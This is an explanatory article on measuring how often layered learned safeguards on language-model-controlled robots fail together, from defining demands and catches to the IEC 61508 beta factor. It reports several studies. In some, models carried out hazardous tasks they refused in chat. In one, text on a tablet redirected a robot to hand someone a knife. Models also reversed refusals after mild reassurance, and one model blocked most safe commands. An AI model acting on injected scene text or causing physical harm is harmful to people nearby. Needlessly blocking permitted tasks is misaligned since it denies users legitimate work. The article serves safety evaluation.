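# Estimating Common-Cause Failure Between Learned Robot Safeguards

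## What it means for robot safeguards to fail together

A robot safeguard is a component that can stop or change a robot's action to prevent harm. On conventional robots, the safeguards limit force, speed and separation distance, and detect collisions. Engineers can specify all of these in advance as limits on measurable quantities.

Hand-written limits on a robot's motion are no longer enough when a language model directs the robot. A large model trained on text and images decides how to carry out a request made in ordinary words, and the resulting motion can respect every limit and still be dangerous. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, filmed a robot arm controlled by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into a bowl of water. Developers therefore add learned safeguards, whose behaviour comes from training. Each of these misses some hazards, so developers use several in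 a row. How much safer the combination is than its best single safeguard depends on whether the safeguards miss the same hazards.

### Where the checks sit

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular robot as having one function that interprets sensor data and another that keeps a record of the surroundings. A planner proposes what to do, and motion planning and control turn the proposal into motor commands. The robot's motion changes the room, the sensors register the change, and the loop runs again. Some newer robots merge several of these stages into one model that maps images and instructions directly to movement. Both designs have a few natural places to put a check.

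The earliest point at which a safeguard can act is the instruction. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run a small arm through a widely used harness, the software that passes camera images to the model and the model's commands to the arm. The harness's only safeguards clamp movements that are too fast or out of bounds. The requests included "put the knife in the toy basket". In 15 hazardous trials the model never refused. It completed the harm in four and failed in the other eleven only because it handled the objects badly. Grover then gave the same model the same camera frames and asked whether it would carry out each instruction. It declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless controls. This second test used recorded frames rather than a live loop, and with only 15 hazardous trials the 95% interval for the stop rate reaches down to 80%.

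The next safeguard checks the robot's plan. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one such checker, RoboGuard, as having two stages. In the first, a language model that never sees the user's prompt turns general safety rules and a description of the scene into formal constraints on what may happen and in what order. The second stage resolves any conflict between the plan and those constraints.

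A scene monitor watches for hazards that the robot's plan could not have included. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitor marks a keep-out region around the child, and the control software keeps the arm outside it, a metre away instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough if collision were the only risk.

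The last place for a check is the motion command. Checks there have traditionally been mathematical, but learned ones now exist. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a filter that takes a constraint in words and steers the arm away from the forbidden object, while still allowing contact with a harmless one.

Zhu and colleagues put three checks on one robot. A task gate screens the instruction, an action gate reviews each proposed action, and a commit gate reviews operations that are hard to undo, currently opening the gripper and pouring. Each gate uses a model to assign a safety score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything that scores at or below its threshold. Over 276 simulated runs, the harm rate fell from 11.23% to zero with GPT-6 Astra as planner, and from 61.23% to 12.68% with the weaker GPT-6 Luna.

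### Counting misses

Measuring how often the gates fail requires a narrower denominator than those harm rates use. A *hazardous demand* is an occasion when the robot would cause harm unless a safeguard acts. A *miss* is a safeguard's failure to act on a hazardous demand. The *solo miss rate* is the share of hazardous demands that one safeguard misses when scored alone, and the *joint miss rate* is the share that every safeguard in the stack misses.

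An 11.23% harm rate over 276 runs comes to 31 harmful runs, so in most runs the robot without gates did little or nothing that a gate would have needed to stop. The gated version also gives the planner the written safety policy, which changes what the planner proposes. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals, and the planner refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues also report that, for their two strongest OpenAI planners, more than 99.9% of the actions the later gates approved were safe. Even a poor gate would reach that figure if the planner seldom proposed anything unsafe. None of these numbers is a miss rate, though any of them could be mistaken for one.

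### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that several are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the arithmetic for AI safety methods in general, and it applies unchanged to robots. With ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, the probability stays at 0.1 and nine of the ten add no protection. Dung and Mai link this to the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes and harm gets through where the holes line up.

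Real stacks fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap, and even a small overlap can make the product of the layers' miss rates far too low an estimate of the joint miss rate. Suppose all ten layers miss the same one in a thousand hazardous demands. Each layer's solo miss rate can still be 0.1, but the joint miss rate is at least 0.001, which is ten million times the 10⁻¹⁰ obtained by multiplying the solo rates. Adding an eleventh layer with the same blind spot would not lower that minimum.

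The joint miss rate of two safeguards, A and B, equals A's solo miss rate times the rate at which B misses the demands that A misses. Multiplying their solo miss rates instead uses B's miss rate over all demands, which underestimates the joint miss rate if the demands A misses are harder for B than other demands.

In an invented example, a kitchen robot has a plan checker, A, which reads each plan before the robot moves, and a scene monitor, B, which watches the camera feed while the robot works. Testers present 1,000 hazardous demands and score both safeguards on every one. A misses 100 and B misses 80, so their solo miss rates are 10% and 8%. These misses include 30 demands that both safeguards miss.

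| | B misses | B acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **A acts** | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

If A and B failed independently, they would jointly miss 10% of 8% of demands, which is 0.8%, or 8 demands. They jointly miss 30 demands, or 3%, because B misses 30% of the demands that A misses (top row), compared with 8% of all demands.

The solo rates fix only the totals in the margins, so the top left cell can hold any number from 0 to 80, and the other three cells adjust to fit. At 0, each safeguard catches every demand the other misses. At 80, A misses every demand that B misses, and the plan checker adds nothing to the scene monitor. Solo tests would give the same results in all of these cases, so measuring the overlap requires running both safeguards on the same demands and counting the ones both miss.

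*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared predicted and observed joint miss rates for checks on software agents, which can do damage such as deleting a database. The test set held 560 actions that a check ought to block. A layer of 174 hand-written text patterns missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts a joint miss rate of about 1.4%, and Yang observed 1.3%, or 7 cases. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplication predicts 1.1%, but they missed 5.2% together, or 29 cases, nearly five times the prediction. Multiplication was therefore about right for the pair with different mechanisms and badly wrong for the pair with similar ones. The test did not involve robots, and the size of the gap could differ for physical hazards.

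All of this assumes that the safeguards are redundant, meaning that any one of them could stop the harm by itself. But Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a caregiver robot whose layers each guard a different property. The layers check, in turn, that the plan fits policy, that the robot may operate in its surroundings, and that the motion is physically safe. Safety needs all three to hold, so overlap between their failures reduces the number of harmful cases. If harm followed whenever *either* A or B failed, the counts above would give 150 harmful cases (100 plus 80, less the 30 in common), while independence would predict 172. Anyone judging a stack should therefore ask, for each hazard, which layers could have stopped it. The speed clamps on Grover's arm, for example, protect against a fast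 swing but miss every knife that travels slowly to the toy basket.

### Why misses coincide

If two safeguards depend on the same component, an error in that component makes both wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they call whatever the safeguards share the coupling factor. The three gates that Zhu and colleagues built use the same decision model, written policy and cameras by default, so a hazard that the policy omits or the cameras can't see is liable to get past all three. Grover's instruction check uses the same model and camera frames as the planner it is meant to restrain.

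The shared part can be a specification rather than hardware or a model. In the experiments of *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard traced back to an error in the language model that writes the safety specification. SafePlan, another checker in the same comparison, has several checkpoints in sequence. They all compare the robot's behaviour with a specification that none of them examines for safety, so they offer no protection when the specification itself is bad.

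Using different models removes only part of the coupling between safeguards. Kim and colleagues note that models from different companies may share training data and design choices, and Bensalem and colleagues note that every layer still processes the same plan. Engineers in functional safety, the field concerned with protective systems, summarize the effect of shared causes as one number, the beta factor.

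**Shared difficulty.** Safeguards with nothing in common can still miss the same case because the case is hard. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that must move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, so a collision check passes the action. A monitor that recognises both the lamp and the pitcher may pass it too, because the danger comes from how the cord connects them.

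Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring joint failure in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. They gave seven frontier models control of a simulated two-armed robot. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium power bank into a pot of water. No model that steered the grippers refused either request, even when given a list identifying the objects. On the physical robot, six models refused those two tasks in 8 of 254 trials. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner request, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers when asked in text.

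Those models were acting as planners, not safeguards, and their training probably overlaps, so we can't attribute all of their agreement to difficulty. The effects of shared training and difficulty are generally hard to separate. Yang estimated that hard cases accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the overlap between judges, depending on how difficulty was measured and a miss was defined. Difficulty alone can still make independently built components fail together, and this effect has been modeled mathematically.

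*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues for layered safeguards because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. An adversary does not choose demands on the safeguards at random. In one simulated task from Zhu and colleagues, text on a tablet screen told the robot to put a knife in a person's hand, and GPT-6.1 Sol, running without the gates, picked up the knife instead of the ketchup. Text in a camera's view reaches every layer that reads that camera.

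The frequency of joint misses is close to irrelevant when an attacker can search for them. In the kitchen example, 30 demands in 1,000 get past both safeguards. That rate sounds tolerable if they turn up by chance, but an attacker who discovers one of the 30 can present it every time. Protection against an attacker therefore depends on how hard the 30 are to find. Yang did not test against an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, and warns deployers who face one not to treat near-independence on the test set as protection.

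### What a joint miss rate covers

Even with no attacker, a joint miss rate applies only to the collection of demands on which it was measured. The same hand-written rules from Yang missed 6.1% of the cases in one collection and 52.9% in another, which covered cloud systems and similar areas the rules did not target. Likewise, the kitchen robot's 3% is an average over the kinds and proportions of demands the testers chose, and it does not limit how bad the worst case can be. An estimate therefore has to state which hazards, rooms and users it covers, and how often each occurs. If the robot moves from a domestic kitchen to a hospital ward, the testers have to count A's misses, B's misses and the overlap again.

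## Deciding what to count as a joint failure

The kitchen example assumed that the testers could tell where one hazardous demand ended and the next began, and that each safeguard's response was clearly a catch or a miss. Neither is obvious on a working robot, so two careful teams could settle these points differently and report different joint miss rates for the same stack.

### What one demand is

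*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks a robot at several levels. It examines each command once, verifies the plan before the robot moves, and then tests safety conditions before and after every action. A tester could count commands, plans, actions or whole episodes, where an episode is one run from the instruction to the end of the task.

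The level matters because a hazard that is common at one level can be rare at another. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction is dangerous to carry out because of a hazard in the scene. Each task came in several forms, from a chat question to control of a simulated arm. In one task, the robot has to clear a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The models put the knife in the toy box in 1 of 60 trials when they wrote out a whole plan in advance, and in 35 of 60 when they controlled the simulated arm one action at a time. Someone who counted only the plans would conclude that a safeguard has almost nothing to catch in this task.

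Commands are too coarse a unit if one command can lead to several hazards. A robot told to tidy up after dinner might carry a knife past a child and later leave a tea towel on a hot burner. If a safeguard stops the first and misses the second, scoring by command would count both hazards together as one catch or one miss. *LabGuard* (2026), which presents a set of runtime checks for laboratory robots, shows that this happens in practice. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, it reports an average of 2.8 violations per episode without the checks and 0.6 with them.

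Time steps have the opposite problem. Suppose the kitchen robot's scene monitor gives ten verdicts a second, and the robot leaves a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the counter for half a minute. If the monitor misses the danger in the first image, it will probably miss it in the other 299, which are nearly identical, and the tester will record 300 misses for one hazard.

The same thing happens to software in general. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a system's inputs tend to move along a path, and when the path enters a region where the software fails, it stays there for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. On the robot, a monitor that loses track of a child may keep planning around the child's old position.

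A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this inflates the sample. If each episode contributes *m* verdicts, and any two verdicts from one episode have correlation ρ, then *n* verdicts carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For a hundred episodes of 300 verdicts each, the 30,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 111 independent ones at ρ = 0.9, and only about 970 even at ρ = 0.1. The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of verdicts in an episode, which is too simple for images taken far apart in time, but the correction is large either way.

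Repeating an episode can also inflate the sample. Alt ran each task ten times per model in each setting with the objects in fixed positions, so the ten runs differed only in the randomness of the model's output. He therefore based his uncertainty estimates on the eleven tasks rather than the study's 11,480 episodes. A tester can calculate the rate from individual demands but has to group them by scenario to judge its precision.

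The unit also has to include retries. When SafeGate rejects a plan, the system gets a fixed number of attempts to repair it before the task is refused for good. If a checker misses 10% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, a planner that submits three unsafe versions has a 27% chance of getting at least one through. People also retry. In Alt's study, a scripted operator argued with any model that declined, and the model had declined at first in 41% of all unsafe episodes, so a score based on the first response would have recorded those episodes as safe.

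For the kitchen robot, a sensible demand is one hazard in one episode. The demand begins when the robot first has a plan that would lead to the harm and lasts until the harm happens or the danger is over, however many attempts that takes.

### Three quantities that people call joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied the defences that stop people from getting harmful answers out of chatbots. They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

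| Quantity | What the tester does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Tests each layer separately, on inputs chosen to defeat that layer | Whether the same hazards can get past each layer somehow |
| Same-input joint miss | Gives every layer the same input | Whether the layers fail together on one occasion |
| Assembled-stack miss | Runs all layers together in their deployed order | What gets past the stack in use |

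The joint miss rate in the kitchen example is the same-input kind.

Shared vulnerability can be complete even when no single input defeats both safeguards. In the knife and toy box example, the testers defeat the plan checker with a plan that calls the knife "the wooden-handled utensil", and they defeat the scene monitor by leaving a cushion where it hides the toy box from the camera. A table of hazards would show an overlap, because both safeguards can miss the knife hazard. But the monitor would have stopped the arm in the first test, where the camera has a clear view of the knife and the box, and the checker would have rejected the plan in the second, where the plan names the knife.

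Separate tests can also miss a joint failure. For example, in dim light the robot's vision software labels a bottle of drain cleaner as cooking oil. The plan therefore says "pour the oil into the pan", and the checker passes it. The monitor makes the same mistake from the same dark image. If the testers had examined the checker with plans that named the bottle correctly and the monitor with well-lit photographs, each would have caught the drain cleaner, and the tests would have shown no shared weakness.

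Neither quantity gives the miss rate of the assembled stack, because a layer that acts changes what the next layer receives. If the plan checker rejects the toy box, the planner may propose the windowsill beside a child's chair. The scene monitor then receives a demand that was in none of its tests, and may handle it worse. The change can also help. If the checker only requires the arm to move slowly, the monitor has more time to react. An estimate from separate tests could therefore in principle be too high or too low, although in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments it was too low wherever they could measure a difference. They treat the same layers in a different order as a different system.

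In SafeGate, the plan verifier and runtime monitor are strongly dependent because they enforce the same contract, a list of conditions the robot must respect. Earlier stages produce the contract, and the planner also receives it as a constraint. If the contract omits a hazard, neither check has the condition it needs to catch that hazard. Testing the monitor with a correct, hand-written contract would not reveal this failure.

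When the plan checker blocks a plan, the robot doesn't move and the scene monitor has nothing to judge. To fill in the two-by-two table, testers therefore have to record the checker's verdict without enforcing it and let the robot carry on in simulation. An assembled run keeps blocking on, so some of the planned hazards will never arise. In one of Alt's tasks, the robot was supposed to knock over a bacterial culture while moving it, but the two GPT models declined to move it, and Alt excluded those 40 episodes. For an assembled stack, it is safer to fix the denominator in advance as a set of starting scenes, so that a layer can't change its score by changing how many hazards come up.

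Someone deciding whether to deploy the robot needs the assembled figure. The same-input figure is more useful for finding out why the layers overlap. Shared vulnerability matters most to someone who expects an attacker, since an attacker can look for a different input for each layer.

### What counts as a catch

A safeguard often has options between stopping the robot and letting it continue, such as asking a person to review the action. Yang scored every result under two definitions of a miss. Under the first, a miss means that the action went ahead, so sending it for human review counts as a catch. Under the second, a miss means that the layer did not stop the action, so review counts as a miss. The joint miss rates quoted earlier from Yang use the first definition, and switching to the second reversed five of the study's conclusions.

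Obi and colleagues count a question to the user as a block, since the task doesn't run. By that rule, SafeGate and the two plain language models they compared it with, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each blocked all 100 unsafe commands. But SafeGate asked the user about 4 of them, GPT-4o about 11 and Gemini about 19. If the user approved all the commands they were asked about, the miss rates would be 4%, 11% and 19%.

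Users may well approve a hazardous action. The operator in Alt's study never gave new information about the hazard, yet in the closed-loop settings, where the model acts step by step, models went ahead in 22% of the episodes in which they had first declined. Across the study, about three quarters of the reversals followed the first mild reassurance. Alt suggests that an override might have to acknowledge the specific hazard, and the same rule is reasonable for scoring a human check. A person who can stop the robot is another safeguard with their own miss rate, and if they know about the scene only from the robot's description, they share its mistakes.

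The effect on the kitchen robot could be large. Suppose that in 40 of its 900 catches the plan checker only asked the household a question, and that the robot proceeds if nobody answers. With nobody home, the checker misses 140 demands instead of 100. Joint misses rise from 30 to somewhere between 30 and 70, depending on how many of the 40 the scene monitor also misses.

Slowing down or taking another route counts as a catch for some hazards but not for others. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) separates hazards that a robot can prevent by adjusting its movement, such as carrying coffee to a spot next to a laptop, from tasks that it has to refuse, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, which is dangerous however slowly the robot moves.

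Stops can also come too late. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 videos of household hazards, each marked with four moments: when the movement first visibly heads towards danger, the point of no return, the deadline for a useful warning (200 milliseconds before that point), and the impact. GPT-5.1 flagged 75% of the hazards, but only 14% between the first visible danger and the deadline. In another 38% of the videos, its warning came before any danger was visible.

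Even a warning inside that window may come too late, because the model needs time to compute and the arm needs time to stop. Pu and colleagues' guard, which pairs a fast model with a slow one, took 3.1 seconds on average, and they note that hazards in moving scenes typically unfold within one second. They argue that the guard makes up for this delay by warning early. That may be true on average, but a tester can check it for each demand by timing when the robot reaches a safe state instead of when the safeguard gives its verdict. Whether a test measures timing also affects which layers look useful. In *CT-SAFR* (2026), a four-layer checking system for robots, removing the fourth layer left the rate of unsafe outputs unchanged at 2.4%, because that layer affects how fast the system intervenes but not detection.

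Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot's response to one hazard must not create another, as it would if an arm froze while holding a hot pan above a child. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and instructions directly into movement, therefore scores separately whether the robot reached a forbidden target and whether a physical incident occurred. On one set of tasks, a version of the robot's policy trained without examples of how to hold still reached the forbidden target in 100% of runs but had a physical incident in only 30.9%. The two measures would therefore give very different miss rates for a safeguard on the same robot. A safety estimate should use the measure that records the harm the safeguard exists to prevent.

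### Who decides what happened

The label on each demand should come from something that doesn't share the safeguards' weaknesses. If the model inside both safeguards also labels the trials, the data will leave out the worst joint misses, those on hazards the model can't recognise. *LabGuard* scores outcomes with a program that is independent of the checks under test. Alt did the same where he could, reading harm directly from the state of the simulator. Chat answers and written plans had no such state, so he used a language model to judge them. Alt labelled 50 of the judged items himself and agreed with the judge on 48, but the judge had called only three of the 50 unsafe, which is too few to show how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right.

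People also disagree. Pu and colleagues had two annotators label every video, and 238 of the 438 needed a second round because the labels or timings differed too much. In one of Yang's three collections, a person outside the project relabelled 224 cases without knowing the original labels, and Yang left out the 31 where the two labels differed. Dropping disputed cases gives cleaner labels, but those cases are probably harder than average, so the remaining set may make the safeguards look better than they are.

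Label errors distort a joint miss rate more than a single safeguard's miss rate. Suppose 10 of the kitchen robot's 1,000 demands were harmless but wrongly labelled hazardous. Both safeguards rightly let them pass, and the testers record 10 joint misses. Those 10 make up a third of the 30 joint misses, but only a tenth of the plan checker's 100 misses. People can examine every joint miss by hand, since there are few of them. Hazards wrongly labelled harmless are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to check them.

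### False stops

A stack misses a hazard only if every layer misses it, but any single layer can stop a harmless task. Yang therefore counted false alarms separately, using 379 actions that a check should allow. Yang left another 180 actions, which deserved only a warning, out of both the miss and false-alarm counts.

A safeguard that blocks every command looks perfect unless the evaluation also counts the safe commands it blocks. In Obi and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked all 100 unsafe commands, but also 73 of the 83 safe ones. SafeGate blocked 6 of the 83 safe commands.

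Overlap between safeguards reduces false stops. If the kitchen robot's plan checker wrongly stops 60 of 1,000 harmless tasks and its scene monitor stops 40, the stack stops between 60 and 100 of them. It stops 60 if the monitor stops only tasks that the checker also stops, and about 98 if the two err independently. Making the safeguards more different can therefore reduce joint misses but increase false stops. Adding up the safeguards' separate false stops can also underestimate the total, because layers affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the layers' separate refusals.

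The best harmless cases are copies of the hazardous ones with the hazard removed. Alt, for example, replaced the knife with a wooden spoon. If the monitor also stops the arm for the spoon, the knife probably had little to do with the original stop. Testers should log which component ended the task, because an unfinished task isn't always a false stop. In 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks in Alt's closed-loop runs, the robot had failed to carry out an action before the task ended, partly because of limits on what the simulated arm could reach.

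### A specification for the kitchen robot

The following would be enough for a second team to repeat the kitchen test and get a comparable number.

1. A demand is one staged hazard in one episode, including any replanning and any argument with the user. It counts as hazardous if the robot causes the harm in simulation while both safeguards record verdicts but cannot act.
2. The joint miss rate is the share of these demands that the plan checker and the scene monitor both miss. Testers record which scenario each demand came from and group repeats when they calculate uncertainty.
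3. A safeguard catches a demand if its response would bring the robot to a safe state before the point of no return, without causing another harm. Later stops are misses, and testers log them separately.
4. A question to a person is a catch only if the robot waits safely and proceeds only after a reply that names the hazard. Testers also report the rate with every question scored as a miss.
5. The simulator's record of the scene determines whether harm occurred. Two people who have not seen the safeguards' verdicts review every joint miss, mixed in with other demands.
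6. Testers then rerun the same starting scenes with both safeguards switched on in their deployed order, and report the share that end in harm as a separate figure.
7. Each scene has a harmless copy. The false-stop rate is the share of these copies in which either safeguard stops the task, measured with the full stack running.

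## How functional safety estimates common-cause failure

The kitchen specification measures joint misses by staging hazards and counting. Functional safety engineers can rarely do this with hardware, because two good sensors may run for decades without failing together. Instead, they estimate the joint failure rate from how often one component fails and a judgement about how much the components share. The usual reference is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on electronic safety systems. Its Part 6 gives guidance on common causes.

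The standard deals with channels, which are sets of parts that can each carry out a safety function alone, such as a pressure sensor with its wiring and electronics. In a *one-out-of-two* arrangement, either of two channels can make the system safe, just as either the plan checker or the scene monitor can stop the kitchen robot. A *two-out-of-three* arrangement needs two of its three channels to work, so that a single faulty channel can't shut down a plant.

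Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. Suppose a technician sets two sensors to the wrong pressure because of a mistake in the manual. The mistake is the root cause, and the use of the same manual for both sensors is the coupling factor. Removing either would prevent the joint failure.

They also point out that after almost fifty years of analysis there is still no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. Smith and Watson's (1980) definition, which they consider perhaps the most comprehensive, leaves out cascades, in which one component's failure brings down the next. It would cover a dark image that makes both of the kitchen robot's safeguards fail, but not a monitor that relaxes its threshold because the plan checker has approved the plan. Both raise the joint miss rate, so anyone reporting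 an estimate has to state whether it includes cascades.

Engineers model a shared cause separately if they can name it and have data on it. Rausand and Lundteigen's example is a pair of pressure sensors connected to one pipe fitting, which can clog. The clogged fitting gets its own entry and probability in the analysis, and a general factor covers the shared causes that nobody has listed. The kitchen robot's camera would get its own entry too.

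### Deriving the beta factor

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor, β, in 1975, and it is probably still the most common way to cover the unlisted causes. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which also fails its redundant partners. If a component fails λ times per hour on average, the model splits that rate into an independent part and a common part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

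The most important failures are dangerous and undetected, meaning the component has stopped working and nobody will know until the next test. If a technician tests both channels every τ hours and finds and repairs every fault, the probability that the system is down when needed, averaged over the interval between tests, follows in four steps.

1. The chance that one channel has failed by *t* hours after a test is about λ*t*, as long as this is small. It rises from 0 to λτ, so its average is λτ/2.
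2. Two channels fail independently of each other at a rate of (1 − β)λ each. The chance that both are down at time *t* is [(1 − β)λ*t*]², which averages [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 over the interval.
3. A common cause takes out both channels at once, at a rate of βλ. The pair then behaves like a single component, so this part averages βλτ/2.
4. The average probability of failure on demand is approximately the sum, [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

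A shared test schedule is itself a weak coupling factor, which is why the second step has a 3 in the denominator. Multiplying the two channels' averages would give a 4. The correct result is a third higher because each channel is most likely to be down just before its test, and both are tested at the same time. Testing the channels half an interval apart reduces the result to about 5/24 of [(1 − β)λτ]², slightly less than the product of the averages.

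As an example, take a sensor that suffers one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and a test once a year (8,760 hours). On its own, the sensor has an average failure probability of 4.38 × 10⁻³. For two such sensors in a one-out-of-two arrangement, the formula gives:

| β | Independent part | Common part | Total | Common share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |
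| 1% | 2.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.89 × 10⁻⁵ | 64% |
| 2% | 2.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.76 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 78% |
| 5% | 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% |
| 10% | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% |

Without common causes, the second sensor would cut the failure probability by a factor of 171. With β at 10%, the reduction is only a factor of 9.5. The total failure probability is always at least β times that of a single channel, so adding a second channel can reduce it by at most a factor of 1/β.

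The common part is larger than the independent part once β exceeds about two thirds of λτ, a threshold of 0.6% in this example. Better sensors lower that threshold. If each sensor failed ten times less often, the independent part would shrink a hundredfold and the common part only tenfold. At a β of 10%, common causes would then make up 99.5% of the total. An engineer who already has good components therefore gains more by separating them than by improving them further.

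The same pattern appears in a worked example from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). The system has three pressure transmitters, electronics that process their readings, and two valves, either of which can shut off the flow. The example uses a β of 10% for the transmitters and valves and 2% for the electronics. The system's probability of failure on demand is 1.29 × 10⁻³, of which the valves contribute 1.05 × 10⁻³. By the simplified formula above, common-cause failure accounts for roughly nine tenths of the valves' share.

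**Unlike channels.** The derivation assumes that both channels have the same failure rate, which is rarely true of a plan checker and a scene monitor. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the usual workaround of using the geometric mean of the two rates (the square root of their product), and warn that it works only if the rates are similar. If one channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the other at 10⁻⁸, the geometric mean is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A β of 10% then gives a common-cause rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, three times the total failure rate of the better channel. That is impossible for the same reason that the kitchen robot's joint misses can't exceed the 80 demands that the scene monitor misses.

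### Scoring a design with Annex D

Engineers can estimate β from expert judgement, field data or a checklist. Field data on joint failures is scarce, so many use the checklist in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, which has 37 questions in eight groups. The group sizes below come from Rausand and Lundteigen, and the examples paraphrase questions listed by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*.

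| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 5 | Do the channels' signal cables follow separate routes everywhere? |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 | Do the sensors use different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature? |
| Complexity, design, maturity and experience | 6 | Have similar designs worked in the field for more than five years? |
| Analysis and feedback of data | 3 | Did the designers look for common causes in the failure analysis and remove them? |
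| Procedures and human interface | 8 | Do technicians service the channels at different times? |
| Competence and training | 2 | Have the designers had training in common-cause failure? |
| Environmental control | 3 | Does access to the equipment have a physical barrier, such as a locked cabinet? |
| Environmental testing | 1 | Has the system passed tests for heat, dust, vibration and similar stresses? |

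The assessor then works through these steps:

1. Decide whether the redundant parts are logic (the electronics that make the decision), sensors, or final elements such as valves and brakes. Logic has its own scores.
2. Answer each question. A "yes" earns a score X and a score Y, and a "no" earns nothing. X is for the part of a defence that works better if the system also runs automatic self-tests, and Y is for the part that self-tests don't affect.
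3. Add up all the X and Y scores. The total determines β for failures that the self-tests can't detect.
4. Multiply the X total by (Z + 1) and add the Y total. This second score determines β_D, the factor for failures that the self-tests do detect. Z depends on how many faults the self-tests find and how often they run. In the 2010 edition it ranges from 0 to 2.
5. Convert both scores into percentages, and adjust them if there are more than two channels.
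6. Multiply each factor by the matching failure rate and add the results. The total common-cause rate is βλ_DU + β_Dλ_DD, where λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and λ_DD the rate of dangerous detected ones.

Self-tests lower the estimate of common-cause failure because a shared cause often doesn't make both channels fail at the same time. If a cabinet overheats, one channel may fail several minutes before the other. A self-test that runs every few seconds finds the first failure in time to shut the machine down safely, whereas a yearly test would find that both channels had failed.

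As engineers commonly reproduce it, the conversion table in the 2010 edition is:

| Score | Logic | Sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to just under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to just under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

The end points agree with the ranges Rausand and Lundteigen give. If a pair of sensors gets 25 points in the X column and 30 in the Y column, the score is 55, so β is 5%. With the best self-tests (Z = 2), the second score is 25 × 3 + 30 = 105, so β_D is 2%.

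The steps in the table are coarse. If separate cable routes and better training raise the sensors' score from 55 to 65, β stays at 5%, but a rise from 69 to 70 cuts β by more than half. Rausand and Lundteigen criticise the checklist for not rewarding fixes to one or two weaknesses. They also find many of the questions ambiguous even for the designers, and the scores rather arbitrary and unexplained.

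Govardhan Rao and colleagues wanted to add 33 questions to the checklist, mostly on human factors and programmable controllers. Because the existing scores are unexplained, they had no basis for scoring new questions consistently with the old ones. They instead start from a maximum β set by the organisation's safety culture (10% if strong, 20% if moderate, 30% if poor) and scale it by the checklist result. An assessor's opinion of the safety culture can therefore change β by a factor of three, even when the checklist answers are identical.

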